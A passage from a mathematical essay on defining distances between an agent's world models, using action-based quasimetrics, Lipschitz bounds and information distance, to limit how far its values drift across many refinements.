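*Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (2025) defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of actions needed to get from one to the other. A program can learn it from records of which states followed which, without data on the rewards or even the actions. The distance therefore contains none of the agent's values, unlike a bisimulation metric built on rewards, and it stays the same when the states are renamed.

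A distance that counts actions depends on which actions are taken as basic. If an agent can carry out each old action with at most $m$ new ones, and each new action with at most $m$ old ones, distances change by at most a factor of $m$, so Lipschitz bounds still hold with different constants. But adding a vehicle that crosses any distance in one action would make all places neighbours. The distance also depends on how the agent weights actions, since it may count a hard action as longer than an easy one.

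Distances based on actions often differ by direction, because of gravity, one-way streets or steps that nobody can undo. A *quasimetric* is a metric that need not be symmetric. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the lowest costs of reaching goals always form a quasimetric. According to *Overview of Quasimetric RL (QRL)*, every quasimetric on a set of states also gives the lowest costs for some decision process. Basing nearness on actions therefore excludes no quasimetric until the particular actions and costs are specified.

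Even with these fixed, how easily one state can be reached from another is a doubtful guide to how close their values should be. Pulling a trigger once can turn a state where someone is alive into one where they are dead, and nobody should want the two to have nearly the same value. The proposal works better for the corridor because the agent had no reason to treat any one step as special. The proposal also compares states only within one model, so an agent that wants to compare its old model with its new one still has to match their states.

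### Adding up many small changes

An agent may refine its model thousands of times, and people who approved its values at the start may want a limit on how far those values move in total. Continuity doesn't provide one, because how small a revision must be to keep the change in values small can depend on the model being revised. Under uniform continuity, the same threshold works for every model, but a thousand revisions that each change $V$ by at most 0.01 can still change it by 10.

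A Lipschitz bound does more. For a series of models $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_n$, it gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |V(x_i) - V(x_{i-1})| \;\le\; L \sum_{i=1}^{n} D(x_{i-1}, x_i).$$

The sum on the left is the total change in values, including changes that later revisions reverse. Those reversed changes matter if the agent acts on its values along the way. The sum on the right is the length of the series, which a topology alone doesn't determine.

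Suppose a forecaster alternates between certainty and smaller and smaller doubts, so that her variances are 1, 0, 1/4, 0, 1/9, 0 and so on. The length of this sequence, meaning the sum of the changes from each entry to the next, never exceeds about 2.29. The standard deviations are 1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/3, 0 and so on, and their length grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a thousand rounds. Both sequences converge to zero. The second farmer's losses equal the standard deviation, so their total change also grows without limit, even though the total change in the variances stays finite.

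The net change from the first model to the last is sometimes easier to control. With the first-day-of-difference distance, revisions that each leave the first 100 days unchanged also leave them unchanged when combined. Uniform continuity then limits the net change for any number of such revisions, without a Lipschitz bound. With ordinary distances on a line, by contrast, many short steps can add up to any distance.

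Under the information distance, splitting one revision into many stages makes the series longer, because each stage adds at least $c$ bits. Hou showed that the length of a long series can't even stay close to the direct distance between its ends. For any two strings $x$ and $y$, there are at most $2^{\delta + C}$ strings $w$ for which the route from $x$ to $y$ through $w$ is at most $\delta$ bits longer than the direct distance, where $C$ doesn't depend on $x$ or $y$. This is because translating between $x$ and $y$ in the harder direction uses nearly all the bits of such a route, which leaves about $\delta$ bits, plus a constant, to specify $w$. If an agent passes through a million different intermediate models, at least one of them must lengthen the route by about 20 bits, less a constant. So no endless series of refinements can keep the distances between its members proportional, even to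 within a fixed error, to the number of refinements separating them.

The table shows what survives for every value function when someone recodes the models and re-applies the same rule for distance.

| Recoding | Continuity | Uniform continuity | Lipschitz bounds and finite lengths | Large-scale shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging 0 and 1 on chosen days | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same numbers | Yes |
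| Moving day 20 to the front | Yes | Yes | Yes, with different numbers | Yes |
| Standard deviations up to 10 into variances | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as in any bounded space |
| Variances of any size into standard deviations | Yes | No | No | No |
| New reference machine for information distance | Yes, but it excludes nothing | Yes, but it excludes nothing | Yes, with different numbers | Yes |
| Arbitrary renaming of infinitely many models | No | No | No | No |
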